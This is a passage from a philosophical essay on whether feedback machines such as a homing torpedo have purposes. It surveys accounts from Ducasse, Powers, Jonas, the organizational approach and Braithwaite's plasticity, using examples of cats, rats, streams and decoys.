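The explanation could instead appeal to somebody who wanted the plant to live. Ducasse thought this acceptable where there is evidence of such a person, but he pointed out that the explanation then relies on a different law, one about agents: if an agent believes that Y depends on X, and desires Y, then the agent is likely to do X. The dependence of Y on X still appears in this law, though "not as something true, but only as something believed".

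That clause takes care of the ring. Ducasse lists three things that must be present in a purposive act:

- The agent believes in some law connecting the act with a result, such as that emptying the drawers will turn up the ring.
- The agent desires the result.
- The belief and the desire together cause the act.

The woman's present belief and desire move her hands as she searches. Her belief is false, but a false belief can cause a search just as a true one can. Ducasse's own example is a prospector who digs because he believes he will probably find gold, and the explanation of his digging is the same even if there is no gold in the ground.

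The proposal does not depend on anything immaterial. Ducasse said that it makes no essential difference whether we describe belief and desire in terms of consciousness or of neurons and nerve currents, and concluded that mechanism and purpose are logically compatible. The proposal also does not reintroduce future causes, since every cause is already present.

This view gives up the plan of describing machines and animals in the same terms. It implies that the torpedo has no purpose, whether or not there is a ship, and that the decoy fools the navy but not the torpedo. Ducasse had already described the refilling of a toilet tank as automatic but "purely mechanical" in 1926.

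Ducasse's test also excludes some animal behavior. He assumed nobody would say a squirrel believes that storing nuts will keep it from starving next winter, so he concluded that its storing is not purposive. He is probably right that the squirrel has no belief about next winter. But it might still have the nearer goal of getting this nut into the ground, and his test would then require a belief about nuts and holes, which is much easier to attribute to a squirrel.

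Human action raises its own difficulties. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* describes someone who sees that the last bus is about to leave, starts running, and misses it by a wide margin. There may be no answer to whether the runner was trying to reach the bus before it left or hoping that the driver would see someone running and wait, because the runner may have felt only dismay. The running was still purposive, though it is hard to name the law that the runner believed in.

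Taylor had a partial reply, because he counted tacit beliefs as beliefs. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses had believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. The runner can have tacit beliefs too. But if a belief need never cross anyone's mind, the main evidence for it is behavior, and the torpedo's behavior is quite good evidence of the same kind. Anyone who grants the man a tacit belief about his chair has to explain why the torpedo does not tacitly believe that there is a ship ahead.

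One could also reverse the order and explain belief through goals. Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, places belief and desire inside a broader theory of goals. He starts with an animal that is built and situated so that, if it does a certain thing now, it will soon reach a certain result. If eating is the animal's goal, it will dependably kill when killing would lead to eating, and climb when climbing would. The cat at the empty hole is hard to explain this way, because crouching there will not lead to eating. A theory of this kind has to mention how things seem to the cat as well as how they are, and how things seem to the cat is close to what it believes.

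### A value set inside the system

Engineers can more easily answer that a thermostat's goal is the setting on its dial, not an outside object, and that this setting exists even if the house never gets warm.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, made this the basis of a theory of behavior. He blamed a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* for misleading a generation of life scientists. An arrow marked "input" enters the diagram at the point where the machine measures its error, and readers took it for a stimulus from the environment. According to Powers, it is the reference signal, the value with which the system compares what it senses. A machine's user sets this value from outside, while an organism's is set by its own internal processes. Powers writes that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose".

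His examples show how an observer can mistake the goal. In a typical experiment, a subject keeps a marker on a screen next to a fixed line, and the experimenter records any gap between them as error. But the subject could instead be trying to hold the marker a steady distance from the line. Similarly, a helmsman might keep the compass several degrees east of the intended course because he remembers that magnetic north lies to the west of true north. In both cases, what an observer would record as error is what the person is aiming at.

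Powers treats whatever a system senses as the sum of its own effects and outside disturbances, and a small calculation on those lines shows both the strength and the cost of his answer. Suppose a heater warms a room by 50 degrees for every degree by which the room falls short of the setting. If *O* is the outdoor temperature, *S* the setting and *T* the room temperature, then

*T* = *O* + 50 × (*S* − *T*), which gives *T* = (*O* + 50 × *S*) / 51

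| Setting | Room when it is 0° outside | Room when it is −10° outside | Room when it is 0° outside and the fuel has run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 19.6° | 19.4° | 0° |
| 25° | 24.5° | 24.3° | 0° |

While the heaters work, an observer can tell without opening them that one aims at about 20 degrees and the other at about 25, because the temperature of each room hardly changes with the weather. Once the fuel has gone, the two rooms are equally cold, but the settings still differ. Each heater still has a goal it can't reach, as the case of the ring requires, but an observer can now identify that goal only by looking inside. So this answer breaks the 1943 rule of ignoring internal structure in exactly the cases that made the answer necessary.

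Suppose a torpedo has a microphone on each side and steers to keep the sound equally loud at both. Its reference value is a difference of zero. In an empty sea both microphones pick up nothing, so there is no error, and by the feedback account the torpedo has already reached its goal. A torpedo with a different circuit, which also compares the loudness with some high value, would have a large error from launch until its fuel ran out. Both torpedoes would chase a ship if there were one, but only the second is looking for anything in the empty sea.

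With the decoy, both torpedoes get everything their circuits are built to seek. Powers would have accepted this. He held that control systems control what they sense, and he wanted to relabel the "output" arrow in Wiener's diagram "irrelevant side effects", because an effect that does not feed back into the system matters only to an observer or a user. On his view, sinking a ship would be one of these side effects, so the decoy did not fool the torpedo.

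That seems a good description of torpedoes, but it fits the woman less well, because she wants her ring and not the sight of it. If a friend slips a convincing copy into a drawer, she will stop searching when she finds it, but she still won't have what she was looking for. Powers could add further reference values, for the ring's weight or the engraving inside it, but a better copy would match those too.

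### Any mouse will do

Another answer keeps the goal in the outside world but doesn't tie it to a particular object. The cat's goal is to have caught some mouse or other, and a description of that condition makes sense whether or not there are any mice in the wall. Similarly, a hotel can advertise for a pastry cook in a town that has none.

This fits the 1943 wording fairly well, since Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote of "another object or event" without saying that it had to be a particular one. It also gives a sensible account of what guides a search. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) uses the example of misplaced car keys. When we look for them, we know what we want, and past experience guides us rather than a future event. The woman has likewise seen her ring many times, and that experience can guide her even if the ring no longer exists.

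The philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn base metals into gold, does not exist. An alchemist could form the idea of it from things he had seen, since he knew stones, lead and gold. But a kind with no members raises a problem about what a kind is. If a kind were simply the collection of its members, the philosopher's stone and the fountain of youth would be the same kind, since both collections are empty, and an alchemist looking for one would also be looking for the other. A kind must therefore be something more like a description. This raises the question of what connects a particular piece of behavior to one description rather than another. The 1943 account relied on signals from the goal object, but a description sends no signals. Scheffler looked for the connection in what the animal had learned.

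This account can explain the torpedo in the empty sea, because a torpedo can be directed to a meeting with some ship even if there is no ship to meet, but the decoy is harder to explain. The torpedo failed if its goal was to meet a ship, but succeeded if its goal was to meet something that sounds like a ship. Its path through the water is the same either way, and it has no past experience that could show which goal it had. Its builders had a goal in mind, but Rosenblueth and Wiener did not want designers to decide this. As Tugby notes, they pointed out in 1950 that a weapon might pursue innocent victims whom its designer never intended it to kill.

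So the description has to come from something other than the outward behavior. Anyone who gives this answer also drops the requirement that signals come from the goal, which made "teleological" more precise than "purposeful".

### If the thing were there

The best way to keep the rule about internal structure is to define the goal by what would happen. No mouse comes out of the hole, but if one did, the cat would go after it and change direction when the mouse did. On this view, the cat's goal is whatever it would reach if that thing were there. Tugby thinks this kind of reply is the best chance for theorists who define goals by patterns of behavior.

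The reply that the cat would chase a mouse if one were there is attractive partly because it can be tested by releasing a mouse and watching the cat, without examining the cat's insides. The same reply can be tested for a torpedo fired into an empty sea by firing a second torpedo of the same make at a real ship. If the second torpedo turns and hits the ship, it is reasonable to say that the first would have done the same, and that it was seeking a ship all along.

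As a definition, though, it has counterexamples. Tugby shows that they closely match those philosophers had found for words like "fragile" and "soluble", which also concern what a thing would do. Suppose a cat is crouching to catch a mouse, but as soon as one appeared, its owner would put down some salmon, which the cat much prefers. Then the cat would not catch the mouse, although that is its goal. The philosopher Lowell Nissen had described similar cases in 1981, in which people have a goal they would not reach. One person means to unlock a door but would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock. Another sets out to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle at once.

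The definition can also assign the cat too many goals. The cat crouching at a mousehole would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't crouching there to get cream.

To handle the salmon case, one could require that the cat keep its present psychological and physical properties until it catches the mouse. This excludes the case because the salmon changes what the cat wants. Tugby replies with a case in which nothing inside the animal changes. Strange shadows from its prey disorientate a bird of prey whenever it strikes, so it regularly wounds its victims without killing them, although killing is its goal. One could then add that there must be no obstacles, as the philosopher Andrew Woodfield suggested on behalf of such theories in 1976. But the list of possible obstacles is endless. If "obstacle" just means anything that would keep the animal from the outcome, the definition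 requires only that the animal would reach the outcome unless something stopped it, which is true of every animal and every outcome.

Impossible goals cause a separate problem. For centuries people tried to construct, with ruler and compass, a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, and a proof in 1882 showed that this is impossible. It makes little sense to ask what they would have done if the construction had existed. On the usual logic of such statements, any statement with an impossible "if" clause is true, so this definition would imply that everyone is trying to square the circle.

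The counterexamples undermine the claim that a cat's being after a mouse *consists* in facts about what the cat would do. We can still find out what a cat is after by seeing what it would do, just as we can still tell that wine glasses are fragile even though philosophers can't define "fragile" without exceptions. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may instead be a real property of certain systems, and that this property makes the statements about what they would do true. That is believable, but it gives up the attempt to define purpose in terms of behavior.

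The decoy case shows that an outward test can distinguish between goals that lead to the same course. The torpedo would hit a ship or a decoy, whichever was there. To find out which it seeks, one could put a silent ship and a noisy decoy in the same water. The torpedo would go for the noise, so the noise is what it was seeking, which is consistent with Powers's view. A submarine captain might follow the same noise along the same course, but he would turn away if he learned that it came from a decoy, which shows that he was after a ship. Nothing the torpedo could detect would make it turn away for that reason.

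### Something that stands for the target

In 1979 the philosopher Frederick Adams proposed that a feedback system works from an inner representation of its target, so it does not need signals from the target itself. In a thermostat, the position of the dial represents the target temperature. If the heating fails, a dial set to 20 degrees still represents that temperature, which remains the goal.

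This sounds like Powers's reference signal, and for a thermostat it hardly matters which of the two one chooses. But a reference value is only a quantity that the system compares with another quantity. A representation is about something, so it can fail to match the world, as when a map shows a bridge that was never built. The woman's memory of her ring is a representation. It is about the ring itself, not the sight of a ring, so the copy in the drawer does not give her what she wanted. The memory is still about the ring after the ring is gone.

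This answer is surely close to the truth for people. But Tugby's objection concerns simple machines, and he finds it hard to see how they could literally represent anything. For example, when the torpedo's microphones pick up the decoy's noise, a voltage rises in its circuits. If the voltage stands for a ship, the torpedo misrepresented the decoy as a ship, and the navy is right that the decoy fooled it. If it stands for noise of a certain pitch, there was no mistake. Opening the torpedo would show where the voltage is and what it does to the rudder, but not which of these it stands for. So this answer abandons the rule of ignoring internal structure, and internal structure is still not enough to support it.

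### Thoughts about what does not exist

The feature of representations that matters here is intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things, including things that do not exist. The term has no special connection with intending to do something. The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano made intentionality central to the study of mind in 1874, and many philosophers have followed him in treating it as the mark of the mental.

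Looking for something differs from an ordinary relation such as kicking in two ways. You cannot kick a ball that does not exist, but you can look for one. And if you kick a ball that happens to be your sister's birthday present, you have kicked her birthday present, whether you knew it or not. But a submarine captain who is hunting an enemy ship in the dark and unknowingly follows his own supply ship is not trying to sink his own supply ship.

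The 1943 definition treated having a goal as an ordinary relation between two existing things. This suits the torpedo, which heads for the loudest thing in the water. If that is a supply ship, the torpedo heads for the supply ship, and we can describe its goal without mentioning any belief. The definition does not suit the captain or the woman, and on that point Taylor's objection succeeds.

Whether the objection also shows that feedback cannot explain purpose depends on where intentionality comes from. If purposes depend on representations, and representations can be explained only by purposes, the explanation is circular. This is a real danger, because a prominent family of theories explains meaning in roughly this way. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe teleosemantics as the attempt to explain meaning by the biological norms that make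 error possible. Most of its supporters find these norms in natural selection, but Barandiaran and Rama look for them in how an organism keeps itself going.

The account is circular only if the purposes that explain representation are the same as the purposes that representation explains. They can differ, as the heart's job of pumping blood differs from the cat's goal of catching a mouse. One might explain what the states of a cat's brain represent by the jobs those states have in keeping cats alive, and then explain the cat's goals by what the states represent. This does not work for the torpedo. Natural selection did not shape it and it does nothing to keep itself going, so if the voltage in its circuits represents ships, that can only be because of the people who built it.

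## The objection that machines serve purposes but do not have them

A hammer is for driving nails only because people want nails driven, so it serves a purpose without having one. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that a target-seeking torpedo, unlike a gun, was purposeful in itself. Jonas thought the torpedo, like the hammer, only served a purpose. His objection to the words "final condition" was about how they had worded their definition, but this one would apply however they had worded it.

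According to Nahas, Jonas answered the 1943 comparison between a patient with purpose tremor and a machine that overshoots by arguing that the patient is failing at something, because he moves his arm in order to drink. A torpedo that swings ever more widely and misses the ship fails only at what the navy wanted. The patient himself wanted the water, and he would still be thirsty if no doctor were there to call his movement a symptom.

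Someone who accepts the feedback account can reply that the torpedo has its own measure of failure, the error that its circuits act to reduce. But suppose a factory worker crosses the wires from the two microphones, so that the torpedo turns away from noise. We could call it a ship-seeking torpedo with a fault or a ship-avoiding torpedo in perfect order. The circuits fit both descriptions, so we have to ask the builder which is right. If the patient's nerves got crossed so that his hand moved the water away from his mouth, he would be annoyed because he still wanted to drink, and he might ask for a straw.

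### A pilot in the torpedo

Jonas supported the objection with a thought experiment, which Sachs (2022) reconstructs in *Naturalized Teleology*. In it, a human pilot inside the torpedo listens for the ship and works the rudder. The purpose clearly belongs to the pilot, and the rest is his equipment. He may depend on instruments for everything he knows about the ship and on motors for every turn, but Jonas denied that this fuses man and machine "into one purposive whole".

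If the pilot is replaced by a regulator, a device that receives the same readings and moves the rudder in the same way, the torpedo's course need not change. Jonas thought the regulator had no purpose of its own, because it is one more mechanical part and can do no more than the others to hold off its own decay. The torpedo as a whole was only an instrument when the pilot was aboard, and replacing the one part that had a purpose with a part that has none does not explain why the whole should acquire one. Jonas concluded that the torpedo is still an instrument, and that the only purposes in the example belong to people.

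Rosenblueth and Wiener had drawn the opposite conclusion from a very similar substitution, in their example of the car that follows a man. Jonas could agree that replacing the driver with a machine changes very little in our analysis of the car's behavior, because in Jonas's view the driver's purpose did not lie in the steering. A pilot keeps his craft on course in order to do something else, such as sink a ship, and he wants to sink the ship for some further reason. A description of what he senses and how his hands respond leaves out these aims.

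Jonas argues that a real pilot differs from the regulator even though he was ordered to attack the target and did not choose it himself. The pilot obeys the order, which a rudder cannot do, and he might have refused. His commander can treat him as one component of a weapon, and describing him by his inputs and outputs is adequate for planning the attack, but this does not turn him into a tool. *Foundational issues of network models in biology* makes a similar point about the steersman, whose Greek name Wiener borrowed for "cybernetics". A steersman can change his destination simply because he wants to.

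The commander's purpose is still unexplained. If he is also following orders, we can ask about the purpose of the person who gave them, and so on up the chain. Jonas thought the chain could end only with what he called "ultimate concerns", the things people live for.

### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

The objection depends mostly on the claim that we have put in a part with no purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept that claim and still reject the conclusion, because wholes often do things that none of their parts do, as a clock tells the time though no single gear in it does. They never said that a regulator lying on a workbench, where it steers nothing, had a goal. They said that the torpedo has one when it is running and the signals from the ship are correcting its course.

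The idea that purpose "spreads" to the hull seems strange only if we think of purpose as something inside the pilot that has to go somewhere when he leaves. If having a purpose is a way of behaving, as the 1943 paper held, nothing has to pass from the pilot to the hull. So the thought experiment does not refute the feedback account, because anyone who accepts that account will describe the second torpedo differently from the start.

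The same reasoning would count against the pilot. No nerve cell in his brain wants to sink a ship, though he does. If parts without purposes can never make up a whole that has one, the pilot has no purpose either. If they sometimes can, we need a reason to think that a pilot's parts can do this but a torpedo's cannot. Jonas had a reason, but it comes from his theory of living things rather than from the thought experiment, which mostly shows that we find it natural to locate the purpose in the man.

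### Need and emotion

Jonas argued that only beings with needs have goals. A stone remains a stone without doing anything, and a torpedo can lie in a rack for years and still be a torpedo. But an animal has to keep taking in food and air and rebuilding its body, or it ceases to exist. Jonas concluded that continuing to exist is an organism's first goal and that its other goals depend on this one. He spoke of the organism's "needful freedom", meaning that it keeps itself distinct from its surroundings yet depends on them for everything it uses to do so.

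The machines of 1943 had something like perception and movement, connected by feedback, but Jonas held that this is not enough for purpose. In animals, need takes the form of emotion, and he thought that appetite and fear make the things an animal perceives into goals. A hungry cat and a well-fed cat may see the same mouse equally well, but only the hungry cat chases it. On his view, a machine that only senses and moves has nothing like appetite or fear to give it goals.

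An engineer could fit the torpedo with a fuel gauge so that it hunted only when its tank was low. This would copy the difference between the two cats fairly well. Jonas would have to reply that running out of food is very bad for the cat, while running out of fuel is not bad for the torpedo, which is still a torpedo when its tank is empty. This seems right, and it is a better claim than the quite different one about where we would locate the pilot's purpose.

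The pilot is an awkward example for Jonas's theory, because a man who rides a torpedo into a ship will not survive, so his goal is not to keep himself alive. Jonas can reply that only a creature with needs can care about anything, and that once it can care, it may come to care about things other than itself. Need would then explain why the pilot can have goals, but not much about which goals he has.

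Jonas's evidence for need in nature was our experience of our own lives. He imagined an observer who knew all the laws of physics but had no body, and argued that this observer would see particles gather and disperse but never pick out an organism. He thought we can pick one out because we are organisms ourselves. Sachs reports that the philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward criticize this as antiscientific anthropomorphism, since it extends what humans know about themselves to everything alive. Their criticism is stronger for bacteria than for cats, which resemble us in many relevant ways. Our own experience of hunger also does not tell us what it takes for something else to lack it.

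### Purposes that came from somebody else

A purpose can belong to both a designer and the thing designed, so the fact that somebody designed the torpedo doesn't show that it has no purpose of its own. Shepherds bred collies to herd sheep, and the herding serves the shepherd, but the collie plainly wants to do it too. A collie that lives in a suburb may try to herd children. Jonas can accept this, because a dog is alive and has needs. But he can't argue that the torpedo lacks purposes *because* somebody made it for something. The same point applies now that people ask whether an AI agent's goals are its own.

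The designer's purpose also doesn't explain everything the torpedo does, as Rosenblueth and Wiener's remark about unintended victims implies. If it loses the enemy ship and goes after the submarine that fired it, it is not carrying out anybody's purpose, but it is still correcting its course toward a source of noise. The navy's purpose explains why the torpedo exists, but what it steers toward depends on its microphones and circuits.

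Much of the disagreement depends on what "having a purpose" requires. If it requires that success matter to whatever has the purpose, Jonas is right, because nothing matters to a torpedo. Rosenblueth and colleagues needed only that the torpedo steer toward something in order to classify kinds of behavior. But they also defended the concept of purpose by appealing to voluntary action, in which we select a purpose, as when we reach for a glass. The purpose we select matters to us, and the torpedo has no parallel to this.

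### Systems that maintain themselves

Several later writers kept Jonas's emphasis on self-maintenance but tried to describe it without relying on inner experience. In 1972 the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis for a network of processes that keeps producing the components that carry out those processes, along with the boundary around them. The standard example is a cell, whose chemistry builds the membrane that keeps its chemicals from drifting apart.

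Maturana and Varela thought biology could do without the word "purpose." They argued that calling a cell purposeful reflects how an observer describes it and explains nothing about how it works. Varela changed his mind after reading Jonas, and in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber he accepted Jonas's argument from our own experience.

Sachs prefers not to rely on that argument and draws instead on the organizational approach, which Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and others developed. Its central term is "constraint", meaning something that limits and channels a flow of matter or energy, as a cell's membrane does. In a living cell, each constraint helps to maintain others and needs others to maintain it, while energy and materials from outside pass through the cell.

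A living cell finds and absorbs its own sources of energy, gets rid of its waste, and keeps its membrane working, so its activity secures some of the conditions it depends on. A pan of oil heated from below does not do this. The oil may organize itself into a pattern of hexagons, which shapes how the oil moves, but the pattern does nothing to maintain the heat it depends on.

The heated house fails for a similar reason. It contains a feedback loop, but the furnace does not make thermostats or supply its own gas. The loop carries signals among parts that somebody else made and installed, whereas a cell's loop includes making the parts. Sachs therefore thinks that Jonas was right about cybernetics but wrong to suppose that no circular process could explain purpose.

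Adding an energy requirement to the feedback account would not be enough to achieve this. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* keeps the feedback account but requires a goal to be a state far from natural equilibrium, which takes a continuing supply of energy to reach and maintain. This rules out a ball coming to rest at the bottom of a pit, but not the house, since keeping it at 20 degrees in January takes a lot of energy.

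The organizational approach explains need well. Things go badly for a cell when its activity no longer maintains the conditions for that activity, even if no one is watching and the cell feels nothing. The approach also shows that Jonas's line does not fall exactly between organisms and machines. A robot that mined its own metal, made its own spare parts and found its own fuel would meet the approach's conditions or come close, though no torpedo does.

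Sachs remarks in a footnote that it is not entirely clear why adding more constraints should turn a system that merely organizes itself into one that determines itself. Self-maintenance also accounts for only one goal, while the cat has many and the pilot has one that will kill him. Barandiaran and Rama try to connect particular goals to self-maintenance. They describe these goals as passing states toward which an animal's perception and movement tend, and as means to maintaining the animal's whole organization of sensing and acting. This is a more promising basis for the cat's interest in the mouse than bare survival, though it is less obvious how it covers someone who sets out to die.

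### The missing agent

Nahas generalizes Jonas's objection. In his view, a goal has to belong to somebody. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, he argues, left out this agent because they asked which behavior is purposeful while deliberately ignoring what sort of thing was behaving. He finds the same omission in biology. In 1974 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr explained the goal-directedness of organisms by a genetic program that natural selection shaped and the organism's cells carry out. Nahas replies that a program gets its purpose from a programmer, so explaining an organism's goals by comparing it to something people make assumes the purpose that needed explaining.

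He draws on two French philosophers as well as Jonas. Georges Canguilhem, who was also trained in medicine, thought that we should explain machines by organisms and not the reverse, because machines extend the human body, as a pulley extends the arm. His 1952 essay *Machine and Organism* contrasts organisms, which build and repair themselves, with machines, which need a mechanic. *From technique to normativity* traces this contrast to Kant, who described an organism as continually producing and preserving itself. Canguilhem added that machines have *more* purpose than organisms, because each machine has a fixed job, while living organs can take over one another's work.

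Canguilhem also saw illness differently from Rosenblueth and colleagues. He would see the patient with the tremor as a man coping with new circumstances, who may learn to hold the glass in both hands or drink only when sitting down. For him, health is the ability to adopt new norms of this kind when old ones fail.

Gilbert Simondon, Canguilhem's student, compared organisms with crystals. A crystal grows at its edge until it has used up the solution around it, whereas an organism keeps forming itself from within and preserves its capacity to change. For an organism, keeping a condition steady is therefore only a means, and Simondon says that a system in perfectly stable equilibrium is dead. Unlike a thermostat, an animal must also know when to stop holding a temperature and reorganize itself.

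This describes a real limit of simple feedback devices, but it is less certain that all machines share it. Nahas's claim that comparisons with artifacts must fail also goes too far. The torpedo does get its *function* from its makers, but the 1943 paper was mostly about its steering, and the torpedo that chases its own submarine shows that not everything a made thing does expresses its maker's purpose. Nahas is more convincing when he says that a goal can matter only if there is someone it matters to. He also grants that finding the agent is not enough. Maturana and Varela's early view shows that one can describe in detail how a cell keeps itself going and still explain every step by chemistry, without mentioning what the step is for.

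### A matter of degree

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, reject the view that living things have goals and nonliving things do not. They count the homing torpedo as goal-directed because the sound spreading from the ship guides it wherever it strays. They also count hurricanes, whose eye and surrounding wall of cloud help keep the storm going, although hurricanes do not meet the organizational approach's conditions. On their view, a beetle is more goal-directed than a torpedo because it contains many more guidance systems, nested and running in parallel.

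They ask why goal-directedness should have appeared exactly when life did. Jonas had an answer, since he thought that being alive and having goals both consist in having to keep oneself in existence. But this will persuade only someone who already thinks that goals require needs. McShea and Babcock also think the organizational approach is too narrow, because it mainly concerns staying the same, while an embryo develops into something else.

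McShea and Babcock are closer to Jonas on emotion than one might expect. Like David Hume, they hold that thinking alone moves nobody to act and that motivation comes from wanting. McShea had already argued in *Machine wanting* (2013) that no machine built purely on logic will ever want or care about anything, because a want is a physical event and cannot be the conclusion of an argument. He proposed trying to understand the physical structure that goal-directed systems share, which leaves room for a machine that wants things. A torpedo guided by the noise around a ship already has a simple version of that structure, but hardly anyone believes that it wants the ship. McShea and Babcock think that apes have wants, and quite likely all vertebrates and octopuses, but they leave open whether plants, bacteria or hurricanes do.

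## Defining purpose by the many routes to one end

A cat that finds one gap in a fence closed will try the next, and if every gap is closed it may climb over. We would take this as a sign that it is trying to get to the other side, even if we did not know whether it was hungry or how its nervous system worked. Tugby quotes the biologist E. S. Russell, who in 1945 counted "the use of alternative means towards the same end" among the marks of goal-directed behavior.

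The Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite used this sign to define purpose. In *Scientific explanation*, a book that grew out of the Tarner lectures of 1946, Braithwaite (1953) treated behavior as goal-directed when different chains of causes would lead to the same end under a range of surrounding conditions. Philosophers call this feature plasticity.

### The set of favorable conditions

An animal, such as a hungry rat that knows its way around a maze, is in some state *e*. The conditions around it that will affect what happens, such as which passages are open, are *f*. Braithwaite called these field conditions. Together, *e* and *f* determine a chain of events in which each event causes the next. Some of these chains end with the rat eating the food at the far side of the maze, and others do not.

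Now keep *e* fixed and go through the possible surroundings one by one. The surroundings that lead to the food form a set. Braithwaite's name for it was the variancy, but "favorable set" is plainer:

*φ* = every *f* for which *e* and *f* together lead to the food

The rat's behavior is plastic with respect to the food if this set has more than one member. Plasticity comes in degrees, so behavior is more goal-directed if it would reach the same end under a wider range of conditions.

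This definition does not need a future cause, because every chain runs forward in time. The rat's present state and surroundings cause each of its turns. Mentioning the goal adds that the rat would have reached the same end in other surroundings. To use this for prediction, let *ψ* be the set of conditions that might hold tonight. If every member of *ψ* is also a member of *φ*, we can predict that the rat will eat tonight without knowing which route it will take.

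The definition does not need feedback either. Rosenblueth and colleagues had to put the snake's strike in a separate class because nothing corrects it on the way. But the strike is plastic, because the snake would hit the frog whether the frog sat a little to the left or right, and each position calls for a different movement. The course of a homing torpedo is plastic too. Braithwaite could also drop the 1943 phrase "may be interpreted", since whether an open passage would lead the rat to the food does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

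In *Teleology*, Tugby points out another advantage. We can test for plasticity by putting a system in different situations and watching what it does, even if we know little about its mechanism. This matters to philosophers who define a part's function by its contribution to the system's goals. Their definition would be circular if we had to know the functions of the parts before we could identify the goals.

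### A rat, a stone and a stream

Suppose three passages, A, B and C, lead from the rat to the food. The rat knows all three and prefers the shortest. It tries A first, then B, then C, and turns back whenever it meets a block. Each passage is either open or closed, which gives eight possible conditions.

For comparison, imagine a hillside with three gullies, also called A, B and C, and a fallen log may lie across any of them. Someone releases a stone at the top, where the ground tilts toward gully A. On another day, a stream starts from the same spot.

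| Open routes | Rat | Stone | Stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | eats, by A | valley floor | valley floor |
| A and B | eats, by A | valley floor | valley floor |
| A and C | eats, by A | valley floor | valley floor |
| A only | eats, by A | valley floor | valley floor |
| B and C | eats, by B | stops at the log | valley floor |
| B only | eats, by B | stops at the log | valley floor |
| C only | eats, by C | stops at the log | valley floor |
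| None | no food | stops at the log | valley floor |

The rat's favorable set contains seven of the eight conditions, and the rat uses three routes, so Braithwaite's definition counts its behavior as directed at the food. We could enlarge the set by adding conditions of other kinds. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* gives an example from Sommerhoff, who published his own theory of goal-directed behavior in 1950. In the example, a rat that has learned a maze on foot swims to the food when the maze is flooded. If our rat can do this, it reaches the food in 14 of 16 conditions, and in seven of those it makes movements it never made while learning.

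The stone seems to be a counterexample, because it will reach the valley floor from almost anywhere on the slopes, and it may take a different path from each starting point. One answer is that only the starting points differ. Tugby cites the philosopher of biology Justin Garson, who notes that theorists like Braithwaite had in mind different surroundings, not just different positions in the same surroundings. When we vary the surroundings, the stone reaches the bottom in only four conditions, always by gully A, and it never climbs out to take gully B.

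The stream is a harder case because it reaches the valley floor in all eight conditions. When a log blocks gully A, the water rises behind it until it spills into the next gully or over the log. If a larger favorable set means more goal-directed behavior, the stream is more goal-directed than the rat.

We can't compare the sizes of two favorable sets until we decide how finely to divide the conditions, and Braithwaite's definition gives no rule for this. A block can stand anywhere along passage A, for example, and if we count each place separately, the rat's seven conditions become hundreds. But no way of counting will exclude the stream, since it reaches the bottom in every condition.

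Braithwaite did say why we don't usually explain streams by their goals. We can work out where water will go from the shape of the ground and the laws of motion, so saying that the water is making for the valley adds nothing. With the rat, we don't know the relevant laws, and we know its favorable set from watching it, or other rats, in mazes. This difference in our knowledge explains why we talk as we do, but it doesn't show that the rat has something the stream lacks. If a physiologist could one day calculate the rat's every turn, the rat would still be after the food. Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for a further condition, about how the parts of a system vary together.

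Plasticity may also be too strict a requirement. Tugby mentions that the philosophers Andrew Woodfield and Ehring have questioned whether goal-directed behavior has to be plastic at all, using examples about cuttlefish and a lottery. A lottery would cause trouble because someone who buys a ticket hopes to win, but only one draw of the numbers will do it, so the favorable set is about as small as it could be without being empty.

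### When the end never comes

If all three passages are blocked, the rat runs up A, comes back, tries B and C, and ends up scratching at the last block. It is plainly trying to get to the food, but its actual surroundings match the one row of the table outside the favorable set. What makes its behavior directed at the food if the rat could never reach it?

Scheffler (1963), in *The Anatomy of Inquiry*, raised this difficulty, known as goal-failure, against accounts like Braithwaite's. His example, as Tugby retells it, is a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. If the door never opens, no chain of causes leads from the pawing to the dog's escape. The dog fails to get out even though nothing it seeks is missing from the world, as the mouse may be when a cat waits at an empty hole.

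Braithwaite has a good reply: the favorable set belongs to the rat's starting state, not to this particular run. The rat scratching at the block started out with the same hunger and the same knowledge of the maze that would have led it to the food in seven other conditions. Likewise, the dog would have left if the door had opened. Scheffler saw that Braithwaite could answer the objection by dropping the requirement that the actual chain reach the goal.

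The reply does not help with impossible goals. No surroundings would have led anyone to square the circle, so the set of favorable surroundings is empty. This account therefore implies that the people who spent years on the problem were not trying to do anything.

Scheffler also asked how we could know what the favorable set contains. He wrote that we have to rely on "the conditions under which similar behavior has taken place in the past". Lowell Nissen later called accounts of this kind "trial and success" theories, because they cover ends that things of some sort have been seen to reach and ignore the many that nobody reaches. When George Mallory set out for the summit of Everest in 1924, nobody was known to have reached it, so no record could have shown an observer under what conditions climbers get to the top. The observer could have looked instead at Mallory's record on other mountains,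 which seems a fair way to learn what he was trying to do, but this requires already knowing which past behavior is similar in the relevant way.

The words "would have" also raise the same problem as the cat that would leave its mouse for salmon. Tugby supposes that the cave door opens on a freezing night and the dog decides to stay inside, although it was pawing to get out. A clause to exclude such surprises works no better for the dog than it did for the cat.

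A better repair is to require only a tendency, which allows a few exceptions. Tugby describes David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's 2008 proposal that a thing has a disposition, such as fragility, if it would show it in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A glass is fragile because it would break in enough of the situations in which someone knocks it, even if it would survive a few of them. Similarly, the dog would leave the cave on most occasions when the door opened, and the night of the deep freeze is an exception. This account doesn't mention goals, and it also fits the rat, which would get its food in seven conditions out of eight.

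A suitable proportion must be low to cover the person with the lottery ticket and Mallory, but if it is low enough for them, nearly everything that a rat occasionally does will count as its goal. The proposal also wrongly implies that a bird of prey that regularly wounds its victims but seldom kills them is trying to wound them rather than kill them.

### Too many goals

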